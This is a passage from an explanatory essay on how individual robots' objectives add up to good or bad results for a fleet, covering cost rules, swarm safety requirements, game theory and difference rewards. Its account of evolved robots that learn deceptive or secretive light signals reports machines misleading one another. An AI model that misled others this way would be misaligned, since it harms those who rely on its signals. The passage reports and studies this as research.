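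### What the cost rule leaves out

Minimising lateness is reasonable in a building where people are waiting for deliveries. Lateness is also easy to compute, which matters when the software has to replan with every request. But a formula with only two times in it leaves out most other things an owner or a visitor might care about. Gerkey and Matarić use the economists' term "externalities" for anything that people consider when they judge the whole system but that the robots' utility calculation omits. They warn that their effects can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

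Battery wear is one omission. The threshold prevents a robot from running flat, but F − I is the same whether a schedule ages the battery quickly or slowly. Energy counts only indirectly, because minimising the time spent on a task also tends to save power, as mxgrey notes. Saving time and saving energy can still conflict. *Rethinking Energy Management for Autonomous Ground Robots on a Budget* (Chavan, Joshi and Brocanelli, 2025) reports experiments that varied the processor speed and top driving speed of a wheeled robot. In real tests, a controller designed to use up a fixed energy allowance drove up to 17% faster than one that minimised energy per metre.

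The sum also ignores how lateness is distributed. Ten tasks that are each three minutes late count the same as one that is 30 minutes late, although that one might be an urgent blood sample. dlfksj found that the default calculator in the code is called BinaryPriorityCostCalculator, so the software apparently distinguishes priority tasks from others, but "binary" suggests only two classes.

Future tasks are missing too, unless they are already in the queue. Open-RMF does have a rule that prepares an idle robot for later tasks. It regularly estimates how much charge the robot would have left if it drove to the charger now, and sends it there if the result is close to the threshold. A user called alex-roba, who puts the margin at 1.2 times the threshold, reports in *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks* that this check never ran for a robot doing many short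 tasks, because it received a new task as soon as it finished the last and was never idle. The software therefore didn't keep the extra margin for this robot, even though a robot that busy needs a reserve most.

Finally, F − I counts only the time of people who have asked for something. It does not increase when a visitor has to step aside for a robot, or when a porter misses the lift because a robot is in it, unless the robot slows down too.

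### When nobody plans the group's behaviour

Open-RMF has a planner with a formula that people can read and criticise, but a robot swarm has neither a planner nor a formula. It consists of many fairly simple robots that each follow their own rules and react to what they sense nearby. The group's behaviour emerges from these reactions, as the shape of a flock emerges from the movements of birds. The approach is attractive because the swarm keeps working when some robots fail, and because adding robots doesn't overload a central computer. Gerkey and Matarić object that the exact behaviour of such systems is difficult, if not impossible, to predict.

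Swarms are hard to specify. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way, but the performance of the system depends on emergent behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) says that in systems of interacting software agents, too, good behaviour by the parts does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, so people have to judge the effects on the whole by the goal of the larger system, which includes people.

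Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that existing robot standards cover the safety of individual robots but not of a swarm. In *AERoS*, they tried to close this gap with a process of the same name, adapted from guidance on the safety of machine learning. The process has six stages: set the scope, write safety requirements for the swarm, decide what data the design needs, model the emergent behaviour, verify the model and deploy the robots. At each stage, the engineers also write down the argument that links their evidence to their safety claims.

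Their example is a cloakroom in which a swarm collects, stores and returns the jackets of between 50 and 10,000 guests. The sample requirements include these:

- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time, where "stationary" means that a robot has not moved for more than 10 seconds.
- The swarm must have less than one collision at over 0.5 m/s in a day of faultless operation.
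- All the robots together may come within 2 m of a person fewer than 10 times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation.
- If 10% of the robots lose all communication, encounters with people may rise by less than 10%.

Most of these limits apply to the swarm as a whole. A robot approaching a guest can't tell from its own sensors whether this is the swarm's third encounter in the period or its tenth. The requirements also cover the bystanders whom F − I omits.

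These requirements are hard to get right, however. If handing over a jacket counts as coming within 2 m of a person, the third requirement allows at most nine handovers in 1,000 seconds, and returning 10,000 jackets would take nearly 13 days. The designers would have to exempt handovers, put a counter between robots and guests, or relax the limit. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers tested all but one in simulation, but the simulated room was only four metres by four. The percentage limit causes trouble in small swarms, because it lets 49 robots stand still in a swarm of 500 but none in a swarm of five.

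A later paper by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, sets out a way to check such requirements, using five robots and three carriers (small platforms that hold the goods). Each robot wanders at random until it finds a carrier, then lifts it and takes it to a deposit area, turning aside when it meets an obstacle. The swarm has a further requirement that none of these rules covers: no robot may enter a red zone at the fire exit in the corner, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. Two robots can break this requirement by being in the amber zone together, even if each follows all its own rules, and checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

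The researchers therefore examine the swarm as a whole. They run 1,000 quick simulations and 10 more realistic ones, each lasting 200 seconds, and record where the robots are and what they are doing. They use these records to calculate how likely the robots are to be searching, carrying or avoiding a collision at each moment, and build a mathematical model that counts the robots in each state instead of following each one. A program called a model checker then works through every state the model can reach and calculates the probability that the swarm meets the requirement. The researchers also check the simulations against tests with real robots.

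Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. A model checker can find a rare sequence of events that nobody would see in a few trials with real robots, while trials with real robots may reveal something that the simulations left out. But the model can be no more accurate than its data, and the researchers average those data over all the trials, which may hide the occasional pile-up. Engineers also can't tell from a failed check which of the individual rules to change, and they still need an objective to choose among the designs that pass.

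### How far ahead to look

Every system objective also covers some period of time, even if nobody states it. Suppose that in the corridor example, where the objective is still the least total distance, a third request arrives from the 1 m mark after the robots have finished the first two. If A did both earlier tasks, it is now at 6 m with only 2 units of charge, so B has to drive 10 m, for a total of 16 m. If the robots split the tasks, A can go back 3 m, for a total of 12 m. If B did both, A is still at 0 m and drives 1 m, for a total of 8 m. Giving A both of the first two tasks, which took the least driving for those two, therefore takes the most once the third is included.

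The result depends on where the third request comes from. If it comes from 10 m, only B has enough charge to get there, and the total is 7 if A did the earlier tasks and 13 under either of the other two plans. If the request can come only from 1 m or 10 m, holding A in reserve has the lower expected cost when the chance of a request at 1 m is more than 3 in 7. With that forecast, A minimizes the fleet's expected total cost by standing still with 8 units of charge while B drives past the middle of the corridor to reach a task closer to A, though an observer might think that A was looking after itself.

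Gerkey and Matarić distinguish instantaneous assignment, which allocates current tasks without planning for later ones, from time-extended assignment, which plans ahead using a list or forecast of future tasks. Instantaneous assignment is quick to compute. With one task per robot, their program found the best allocation for 300 robots and 300 tasks in less than a second on a processor that was slow even in 2004. Time-extended assignment is much harder to compute because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially, making it infeasible to check them all even for fairly small problems.

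A system can also lose utility when it assigns tasks without knowing which ones will come next. If tasks arrive one at a time and the robots can't swap them later, giving each task to the best-suited free robot guarantees only a third of the utility of the best plan made with hindsight. No method can guarantee more without a forecast. This is a worst case, and Gerkey and Matarić think simple methods do much better on typical problems.

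The period also determines whether unused charge is a reserve or a waste. Chen, Harwell and Gini (2019), in *Maximizing Energy Battery Efficiency in Swarm Robotics*, object to the usual measure of a swarm that gathers objects, which is the number of objects divided by the time taken. They divide by energy instead, and they count both the energy the robots have used and the energy left in their batteries at the end:

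efficiency = objects collected / (energy used + energy remaining).

Suppose two swarms each collect 100 objects. One uses 400 units of energy and has 100 left, which gives an efficiency of 0.20. The other uses 450 and has none left, so it gets a higher score, 0.22, despite using more energy. This is sensible if the robots won't be needed again, since the first swarm charged its batteries with 100 units that it never used. It would be a poor way to judge a hospital's robots if they have more deliveries to make in the evening. Chen and colleagues themselves mention that a swarm with a limited supply could use the energy it saves for later work.

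In their simulations of swarms of 2 to 256 robots, all three versions of their charging method outperformed swarms that did not manage their energy. The most consistent gains came from the version in which a robot stopped going out once its estimate of the energy it needed reached the battery's full capacity. The researchers think this worked because only a few robots were needed to find the last objects, so a robot that stayed in the nest with a full battery was, by their measure, helping the swarm.

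Saving energy can also harm a fleet. Chavan and colleagues consider a fleet manager who has already given each robot an energy allowance for its task. If a robot drives slowly to use less than its allowance, the customer's food arrives late, and the fleet may gain nothing because the schedule had already set that energy aside for the trip. Their faster controller used 95% of its allowance in the real tests. The other 5% was worth keeping if the manager could reassign it. Some reserve is prudent in any case, because seven extra obstacles raised the energy needed for one test route from about 2,230 joules to 3,050.

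The hospital robot that leaves a blood sample behind at 20% charge may therefore be doing what is best for the system. If it makes the delivery, it may have to spend the next hour and a half charging, just as the wards send down their morning samples. Two managers who both count late samples across the whole hospital could disagree about what it should do. One who counts them hour by hour would want it to deliver now, while one who counts them over the whole day might want it to charge first, but would need a forecast of the morning's requests to be sure.

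## How good individual choices add up to a bad result

Even if the two managers agree on what to count and over what period, their robots may produce a poor result without any robot malfunctioning, because each robot makes its own choice and the choices interact. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to show the problem with two robots and some arithmetic.

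### Serve or save

Two robots each start with 1 point. At the same time, each chooses either to serve, by spending charge on a job that benefits both, or to save its charge. Each time a robot serves, it loses 3 points and the job yields 4, which the two robots split equally. Each robot tries to finish with as many points as it can.

If both serve, each ends with 1 − 3 + 2 + 2 = 2 points. If both save, each keeps 1. If only one serves, it ends with 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, and the saver ends with 1 + 2 = 3. The table gives the result for one robot:

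| | The other serves | The other saves |
|---|---|---|
| This robot serves | 2 | 0 |
| This robot saves | 3 | 1 |

Saving is better by one point in both columns, so the robot doesn't need to predict what the other will do. The other robot faces the same table, so both save and get 2 points in total, when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both robots save, they are in an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. A robot that switched to serving would drop from 1 point to 0. When both serve, they are not in an equilibrium, because either could go from 2 points to 3 by saving. The group's loss is measured by the price of anarchy, where "anarchy" means only that nobody coordinates the choices. It is the system optimum's value divided by the value of the worst equilibrium, here 4 / 2 = 2.

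The ratio can mislead. If each robot started with 10 points instead of 1, the totals would be 22 and 20, and the price of anarchy would fall to 1.1, although the group would still lose two points. The ratio is most useful when zero has a clear meaning, as it does for minutes or deliveries.

The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose the server loses k by doing a job worth v, which n robots share equally. The server gets back only v/n, so it skips the job whenever v/n is less than k, even though the group benefits whenever v is more than k. If k is 3, a group of two skips beneficial jobs worth between 3 and 6, and a group of ten skips those worth between 3 and 30. The group of ten would skip a job worth 29 because the server would get back only 2.9.

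This calculation is the same whether the robots have one owner or several, although a single owner can change how every robot is scored. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that control all of their own software agents. It lists six ways such a group can fail, one of which is that agents with individually rational objectives produce a poor collective result.

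### Congestion

Robots can also get in each other's way when each does its job as fast as it can. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920, with two roads between the same two places. In a robot version, 100 robots have to cross a warehouse by one of two aisles. The wide aisle always takes 10 minutes. The narrow aisle is shorter but slows down as it fills, so that when x robots use it, each takes x/10 minutes.

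The narrow aisle never takes more than 10 minutes, so a robot can't do better by choosing the wide one. If all 100 robots take the narrow aisle, each needs 10 minutes, and the total is 1,000. This is an equilibrium. But if only x robots take the narrow aisle, the total is

x × x/10 + (100 − x) × 10,

which is lowest when x is 50. Half the robots then need 5 minutes and half need 10, for a total of 750. Since time is a cost, the price of anarchy is the equilibrium's total divided by the optimum's: 1,000 / 750 = 4/3.

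The robots miss the optimum because each minimizes only its own travel time. When 50 robots are using the narrow aisle, another can join them and cross in 5.1 minutes, instead of 10 in the wide aisle. But it delays each of the other 50 by 0.1 minutes, or five minutes in all. Its choice therefore adds 10.1 minutes to the total travel time, slightly more than the 10 minutes it would have added by taking the wide aisle.

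Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this small example is the worst case for networks in which the delay on each road is a constant plus an amount proportional to the traffic. In any such network, however large, selfish routing takes at most 4/3 of the best possible total time. The proof treats each vehicle as a negligible part of the traffic, so the ratio can be higher with a few bulky robots. It can also be higher when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow aisle took 10 × (x/100)⁴ minutes, the best plan would send about 67 robots through it, for a total of 465 minutes, while the equilibrium would still take 1,000. The price of anarchy would be about 2.15, and steeper curves can raise it without limit. A hospital lift that works well until it is suddenly full probably behaves more like the steep curve.

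When traffic is light, selfish routing may waste no time. With 40 robots in the original example, all of them take the narrow aisle and each crosses in four minutes, which is also the best plan for the group. With 60, the robots spend a total of 360 minutes crossing at equilibrium, compared with 350 under the best plan. An owner who tests a small fleet might therefore see no conflict, then buy more of the same robots and start losing time.

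Self-driving cars change the problem, because one company can choose routes for many cars at once. Suppose the aisles are roads and the robots are 100 cars. One company runs 50 of them, while the drivers of the other 50 each take whichever road is faster for them. The results depend on what the company tells its cars to minimise:

| The company's cars minimise | Average for the company's cars | Average for other drivers | Total for all cars |
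|---|---|---|---|
| Each car's own time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| The company's total time | 8.75 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 812.5 minutes |
| Everyone's total time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 750 minutes |

In the second row, the company sends 25 of its cars down each road for its own benefit, but the other drivers save twice as much time per trip as its passengers do. In the third row, all 50 of the company's cars take the slow road. Total travel time is now as low as it can be, but the company's passengers save no time compared with the first row, and they might object to always being sent the slow way.

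Real traffic would complicate these figures, since drivers might make extra trips once the fast road cleared. But the conflict between the last two rows would remain, because the company can reduce the total further only by making its own customers' trips longer.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

In all these examples except the last row of the table, some or all of the vehicles ignore the effects of their choices on others. It is tempting to conclude that robots that all cared about the group's total would reach the best one. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, has a counterexample with two agents called Whiff and Poof, each of whom can push a button or leave it alone:

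| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Each number is the value of the whole outcome, which both agents want to be as high as possible. If Poof doesn't push, the outcome is worth 0 if Whiff pushes and 6 if Whiff doesn't, so Whiff does best not to push. The same is true of Poof. When neither pushes, each has therefore done the best it could given what the other did, but they get 6 when they could have had 10.

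Regan criticizes act utilitarianism, the moral theory on which an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have a better outcome. Whiff and Poof both satisfy the theory when both push, and also when neither does. In game-theoretic terms, these are two equilibria, and the price of anarchy is 10/6, or about 1.67. Unlike in the serve-or-save game, the optimum is an equilibrium, so neither agent has a reason to leave it once both are there, and their difficulty is reaching it.

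Whiff and Poof can fail to cooperate because each thinks the other is unlikely to push. If Whiff thinks that Poof will push with probability p, the expected value of pushing is 10p and that of not pushing is 6(1 − p), so Whiff should push only if p is more than 3/8. If both put the probability at 30%, pushing is worth 3 and not pushing 4.2. Neither pushes, which confirms what each expected of the other. Two robots that can lift a heavy trolley only together could fail in the same way if each goes to the trolley only when it expects the other to come.

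Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, traces the difficulty to the idea that an agent's options are simply given. What Whiff can achieve depends on what Poof will do, which depends partly on what Poof thinks is right. Hayward argues that moral guidance therefore can't consist only of reacting to the world as one finds it, because moral reasons help to shape that world.

Regan proposes a two-step procedure. An agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, and then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. If Whiff and Poof follow the procedure, both push. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the theory, also considers the case in which Poof refuses to cooperate and doesn't push. Whiff then shouldn't push either, which secures the outcome worth 6.

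The first step is hard for a robot because if Whiff wrongly takes Poof for a cooperator and pushes alone, the result is 0, which is worse than if neither had tried. The obvious remedy is to exchange messages before acting. Since both robots want the same outcome, neither gains by lying. In the serve-or-save game, by contrast, a robot would prefer that the other believe its promise to serve, and would then do better by saving.

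### Signals in evolved robots

Experiments with evolved robots show how communication affects a group in both situations. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with a "food" source and a "poison" source. Both sources gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

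Emitting light did not itself put a robot at a disadvantage, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight of the ten robots could fit around it and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot that advertised the food was therefore doing something like serving in the two-robot game.

The researchers compared four treatments. The robots in a colony were either identical copies or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. Each treatment had 100 colonies, ran for 500 generations and was repeated 20 times from new random networks. In control runs, they disabled the blue lights.

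In three of the four treatments, colonies with lights did better than those without. The exception was the treatment with unrelated robots and individual selection, where colonies with working lights did significantly worse than those without. In all 20 repetitions of that treatment, the robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of those repetitions they were still attracted to blue light.

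Floreano and colleagues call the signals deceptive. The word describes the signals' effect, since it would be odd to say that controllers with only ten input and three output neurons intended to deceive. The researchers suggest that the behaviour evolved in stages. The first robots flashed at random, and since robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner. Once most robots did so, a robot could reduce competition at the food by lighting up somewhere else. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this account.

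Identical robots selected by colony had no such conflict, but their problem was more like Whiff and Poof's. In 12 of the 20 repetitions, they evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, they evolved to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 compared with 197.0, but none of the eight populations switched to it in the last 200 generations. The signal and the response had to change together to bring any gain, because robots that still avoided blue light would have driven each other away from the food by lighting up near it.

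A convention that worked badly was easier to abandon. In two other treatments, robots that found the poison signalled it only 18% of the time in one and 24% in the other, compared with 82% for the identical robots selected by colony. Four populations in those two treatments switched to signalling food.

Among the colonies without lights, unrelated robots selected by colony scored lowest, so selecting whole colonies did not solve the problem by itself. Floreano and colleagues attributed the differences between the treatments to how efficiently selection worked. When colonies are selected as units, a robot passes on its program only if its colony does well, regardless of its own performance.

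In a follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, as robots learned to find the food while still flashing at random. It then fell, because robots that stayed dark near the food had fewer competitors there. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food.

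The information never disappeared completely, however, and 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half the time they were near the food. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by lighting up. Individual selection for staying dark therefore weakened before the robots became fully secretive, even though nobody had designed a limit.

### When robots evolve to help

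Floreano and Keller describe foraging experiments that closely parallel the serve-or-save game. Ten small robots pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could push a small token, which earned 1 point for that robot alone. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for each of the ten robots in the group. When the arena had only large tokens, robots learned to push them together in all 20 repetitions. When it had both sizes, unrelated robots specialised in small tokens, since a large one earned each pusher the same 1 point for more effort. Groups of identical robots mostly pushed the large ones.

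How closely related do robots have to be before they evolve to help? The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a rule in 1964: helping spreads when

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is their relatedness, which is 1 for identical copies and 0 for robots no more alike than any two in the population. Biologists find the rule hard to test with numbers, because they can rarely measure the costs and benefits of an animal's behaviour.

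With robots, researchers can set the costs and benefits themselves. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) simulated 200 groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a wall. For each item, a robot's neural network determined whether the robot kept a reward worth c or gave the other seven robots a reward worth b to share. Five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit made 25 combinations, and 20 populations evolved for 500 generations under each.

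Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, the average stayed near its initial level of one half, while individual populations drifted up or down. When c/b was 0.01, an item was worth 100 times as much to the others as to the robot that kept it. At that ratio, robots with a relatedness of only about 0.25 shared nearly everything. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, although each would have been far better off in a group where everyone shared.

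In the serve-or-save game, a robot that serves loses 1 point on balance and gives the other robot 2, so c/b is 1/2. If robots evolved by playing it, Hamilton's rule predicts that serving would spread once their relatedness was above 1/2. Relatedness matters in these experiments because a program that helps its own copies gets into the next generation more often. An owner can't solve the problem by buying ten identical robots with a fixed instruction to maximise their own points, because any two of them will read the table and save.

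In animals and people, help can also evolve between unrelated individuals if they meet repeatedly and return favours, which requires memory. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that when paired robots couldn't remember the past, unrelated partners evolved very low rates of helping in all ten runs. The best of these robots helped less often than they would have by chance, so they were avoiding it.

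The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* concludes that the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare, the better the swarm meets its user's objective. The foraging experiments support this, but the eight populations that kept signalling poison show that a close match can still produce a poor result.

### Two robots in a narrow passage

Robots that compete for space cause a different kind of loss, because the contest itself takes time. In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell had two round robots, each 33 cm across, drive repeated loops that shared a passage about 53 cm wide. The robots entered it from opposite ends, and when they met inside, one had to back out.

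Two robots that meet in a passage can settle which one gives way through a contest that favors the one that has come further. After they bump, both reverse and then drive forward until they bump again. The robot that has come further reverses less, so over several bumps it pushes the other back. This makes sense for the group because the robot that gives way has less progress to lose. Mitra and Shell compared this contest with a fixed pecking order, in which the same robot always gives way.

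When the robots met near one end of the passage, the contest was short and the right robot usually won. When they met near the middle, both had come about equally far, so it hardly mattered which one won, but the contest took a long time. The contests did worse as the passage got longer, and in long passages the pecking order worked better, even though it didn't depend on which robot had come further.

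It could also shut one robot out completely. In a simulation with a 30 m passage and short 15 m loops for both robots, the dominant robot finished more than 15 laps in 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), while the other never got through. A manager who counts total laps might accept this, but one who counts deliveries to the worst-served ward would not.

Mitra and Shell also improved the contest by letting a robot give up early. In their tests, whether a robot gained or lost ground in the first exchange predicted the final outcome about 90% of the time. A robot that retreats as soon as it starts losing saves time for both robots, but sometimes gives up a contest it would have won.

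Frequent conflict does not always harm the group. For some combinations of loop lengths, the simulated robots met often but still finished their work quickly because they lost little time in each contest. For others, they met rarely but lost a lot of time at each meeting. With loops of 145 m each and one robot always dominant, the two robots completed almost the same number of laps, because they seldom met and the dominant robot was about to leave the passage when they did. An engineer who counted conflicts and tried to eliminate them could put in a lot of effort without increasing deliveries.

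Zuluaga (2005), in *Rage Amongst the Machines*, also got mixed results, using six simulated robots in an office. Earlier work had found that contests over which robot gives way improved the team's performance, but that setting each robot's level of "aggression" at random worked as well as any more sophisticated method. At many doorways it makes no difference who wins, as long as one robot gives way. Zuluaga instead based aggression on either how much work a robot had already put into its task or how long it had been in the narrow part of the corridor. With both methods, the robots moved significantly more goods than with random aggression, but only under some special circumstances.

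They fail, for example, when a single robot meets a queue coming the other way. If the single robot has put in more work than the robot at the head of the queue, it wins and the whole queue has to reverse, even though the group would do better if the single robot backed out. A stalled robotaxi can similarly hold up the traffic behind it, including ambulances. Zuluaga points out that the queue might win if the robots could communicate. Without communication, the single robot can't tell whether its opponent is alone or has four others behind it.

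## Designing robots' objectives to serve the system's

When two robots both save their charge, although both would do better if both served, each is maximising a score that an engineer wrote and can change. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center turned this idea into a general design problem. Their paper *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* considers any system in which each agent tries to raise a private score while a system objective G, called the "world utility", rates the behaviour of the whole. The designer has to choose the private scores so that agents pursuing only those scores also raise G.

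Tumer and Wolpert did not want to rely on a detailed model of the system, because designers usually can't build one for a very large system. They assumed only that each agent's learning program is reasonably good at raising whatever score the designer gives it.

### What a good score needs

A robot's score should rise only when G rises. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, state this condition exactly. Take two joint actions, z and z′, that differ only in what robot i does. They call robot i's score g_i "factored" if

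g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

The points in the serve-or-save game fail this test, because when a robot switches from saving to serving, its own result falls by 1 while the two robots' total rises by 1.

The robot must also be able to detect its own effect on its score. Tumer and Wolpert call this learnability and treat it as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is how much the score changes when the robot changes its action, and the noise is how much it changes when the other robots change theirs.

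G itself can serve as every robot's score. It is factored by definition, but in a large group it is hard to learn from. Suppose G is the number of deliveries that 100 robots make in a day, and each robot's count varies independently with a standard deviation of one. The total for the other 99 then varies with a standard deviation of about ten, so a robot that finds a way to make one more delivery a day can hardly detect the effect on G. As *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out, a robot that performs badly will also get a good score whenever its teammates do well. A robot scored only on its own deliveries can learn quickly, but it may learn to be greedy.

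A designer might therefore mix the two. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the mixture as

score = α × own payoff + (1 − α) × team payoff,

where α is between 0 and 1. In the serve-or-save game, with the total as the team payoff, serving changes a robot's score by −α + (1 − α), or 1 − 2α. The robot serves if α is below one half.

The right weight varies from task to task, however, and a badly chosen mixture can teach robots the wrong behaviour. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (2019) gives an example with two exploration rovers and two points to observe. One rover can reach only the nearer point. The other can reach both but is also closer to that one. Each rover gets an individual reward for being close to any point, and the team gets a reward for observing both. Rovers trained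 on a fixed mixture of the two rewards learned to go to the nearer point, so neither visited the far one. Training on the team reward alone also failed, because the rovers received it too rarely to learn anything useful.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's own solution is to score each robot by the difference it makes:

D = G(all) − G(all, with this robot on its default action).

G(all) is the system's value given what every robot actually did. To compute the other term, the designer replaces this robot's action with a fixed default, such as standing still, and leaves the other robots' actions unchanged. Tumer and Wolpert call the difference between the two terms the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

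The subtracted term does not depend on what the robot does, so when the robot changes its action, D changes by exactly as much as G. D is therefore factored whatever default the designer picks. D is also easier to learn from than G, because much of what the other robots do affects both terms equally and cancels out. In the fleet of 100, it cancels completely, and a robot that makes one more delivery raises its score by one.

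In the serve-or-save game, let G be the two robots' total and let saving be the default:

| | G if this robot serves | G if this robot saves | D for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other serves | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The other saves | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Saving always scores 0, and serving now adds 1 whatever the other robot does, so both robots serve and the total is 4. Serving uses as much charge as before, but the robots no longer base their choice on how much they have left.

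The difference reward also removes the waste in the warehouse with two aisles. Let G be minus the total crossing time for the 100 robots, with the wide aisle as the default. The 50th robot to choose the narrow aisle cuts the total from 750.1 minutes to 750, so its D is 0.1. A 51st robot would raise the total back to 750.1, making its D −0.1, so it takes the wide aisle instead. The robots therefore settle on the best split, 50 in each aisle, without a central planner.

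The difference reward D does not help Whiff and Poof, Regan's two agents, if neither expects the other to push the button. An agent that pushed alone would cut G from 6 to 0 and receive a D of −6. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge that the equilibria of a factored system are local maxima of G, which may not be the highest value available. Exploration tasks can have the same problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a version in which some points count only if several rovers observe them together. A rover that reaches such a point alone adds nothing to G, so its D is the same as if it had never set out.

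Robots also have to reach an equilibrium before they can benefit from it. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (Smyrnakis and Veres, 2018) describes a game in which two players each score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If they start with a mismatch and both switch every time, they never match. In the paper's method, each robot predicts the others' next actions from their past actions and picks its best reply. Smyrnakis and Veres prove that, with high probability, the robots won't keep switching together forever, and that they reach an equilibrium in games with a common measure of progress, such as those that difference rewards create.

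### Rovers that learn to spread out

Agogino and Tumer tested the difference reward on simulated planetary rovers. Ten rovers started from the same place on a 100-by-115-unit plane and made 15 moves in each run. They had to observe points of interest, each with its own value. Each rover's controller evolved separately from its own set of ten small neural networks.

G counted only the closest observation of each point:

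G = sum over all points of (value of the point / squared distance to the closest rover).

Suppose a point is worth 400, rover A is 10 units away and rover B is 20 units away. The point contributes 400/10² = 4 to G. Without A, it would contribute 400/20² = 1, so A's difference reward for this point is 3. B's is 0, because removing B would not change G. Agogino and Tumer also tried a selfish score, which rewards each rover as if it were the only one. A gets 4 and B gets 1, and B could raise its score by moving closer to the point even though A already observes it better.

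When the points stayed in the same places, rovers with the difference reward did best by a wide margin. Rovers with the selfish score learned quickly at first, since approaching a point is a simple skill, but then stopped improving. Rovers using G learned slowly but eventually overtook them. The difference reward also worked best when points lost value with each observation, a harder task in which rovers using G fell further behind, and when thirty rovers had to observe thirty points that moved to new random places before every run. The selfish score did especially badly in this last test, probably because it drew rovers to valuable points that others were already observing.

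Agogino and Tumer put the advantage over G at up to 600%. In the thirty-rover test, all the total scores they plot lie between about 1,100 and 1,450, so the 600% must come from one of the other tests or from another measure. *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) reports a gain of up to 400% in a harder version with faulty sensors and limited communication. The gain grew with the number of rovers and the amount of noise, as expected from the argument about signal and noise.

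Tumer and Wolpert found a similar pattern in a task without robots. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the aim was for the devices' errors to cancel out. With 100 agents, those scored on G had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average value of G over the agent's possible actions, instead of its value for one default action. With 1,000 agents, this variant did up to 20 times better than a simple search that tried random sets and kept the best.

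### Estimating what would have happened

To calculate D, a robot needs to know what G would have been if it had acted differently. *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) explains why this is often impossible in practice. The calculation requires the state and actions of the whole system, which a single robot rarely knows, and the formula for G, which the robots usually don't have.

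Colby and colleagues estimate the difference reward instead of calculating it. After every step, all the robots receive the current value of the system's objective, G, and no other information about the system. Each robot learns what G tends to be after each of its own actions, then subtracts its estimate for the default action from the latest value. The estimate is poor at first because G also depends on the other robots, but it improves as their behaviour becomes more regular. In simulations, the method achieved up to 98% of the performance of the exact difference reward, and the team also tried the learned behaviour on real wheeled robots. Somebody must still measure G and broadcast it at every step, which would be difficult for a hospital that learns only at the end of the day how many samples were late.

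Estimates can also fail. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) trained teams to spread out over landmarks on a 10 by 10 grid. Teams with exact difference rewards always learned to do well. When a neural network had to learn the reward first, it could fit the situations seen in training but predict wrongly in new ones.

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) derives each agent's score from rankings by the language model GPT-4o. In a simulated rescue, the score rose when an agent turned towards the right victim, well before reaching them, which gave the agent more to learn from. But it fell when a teammate made progress and the agent itself did nothing special, which the researchers suggest discourages laziness. A difference reward would stay at zero for an agent that kept to its default action. Sometimes the team needs an agent to keep to that action, as when one robot on a corridor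 saves its charge for the next request.

### Auctions, and payments for telling the truth

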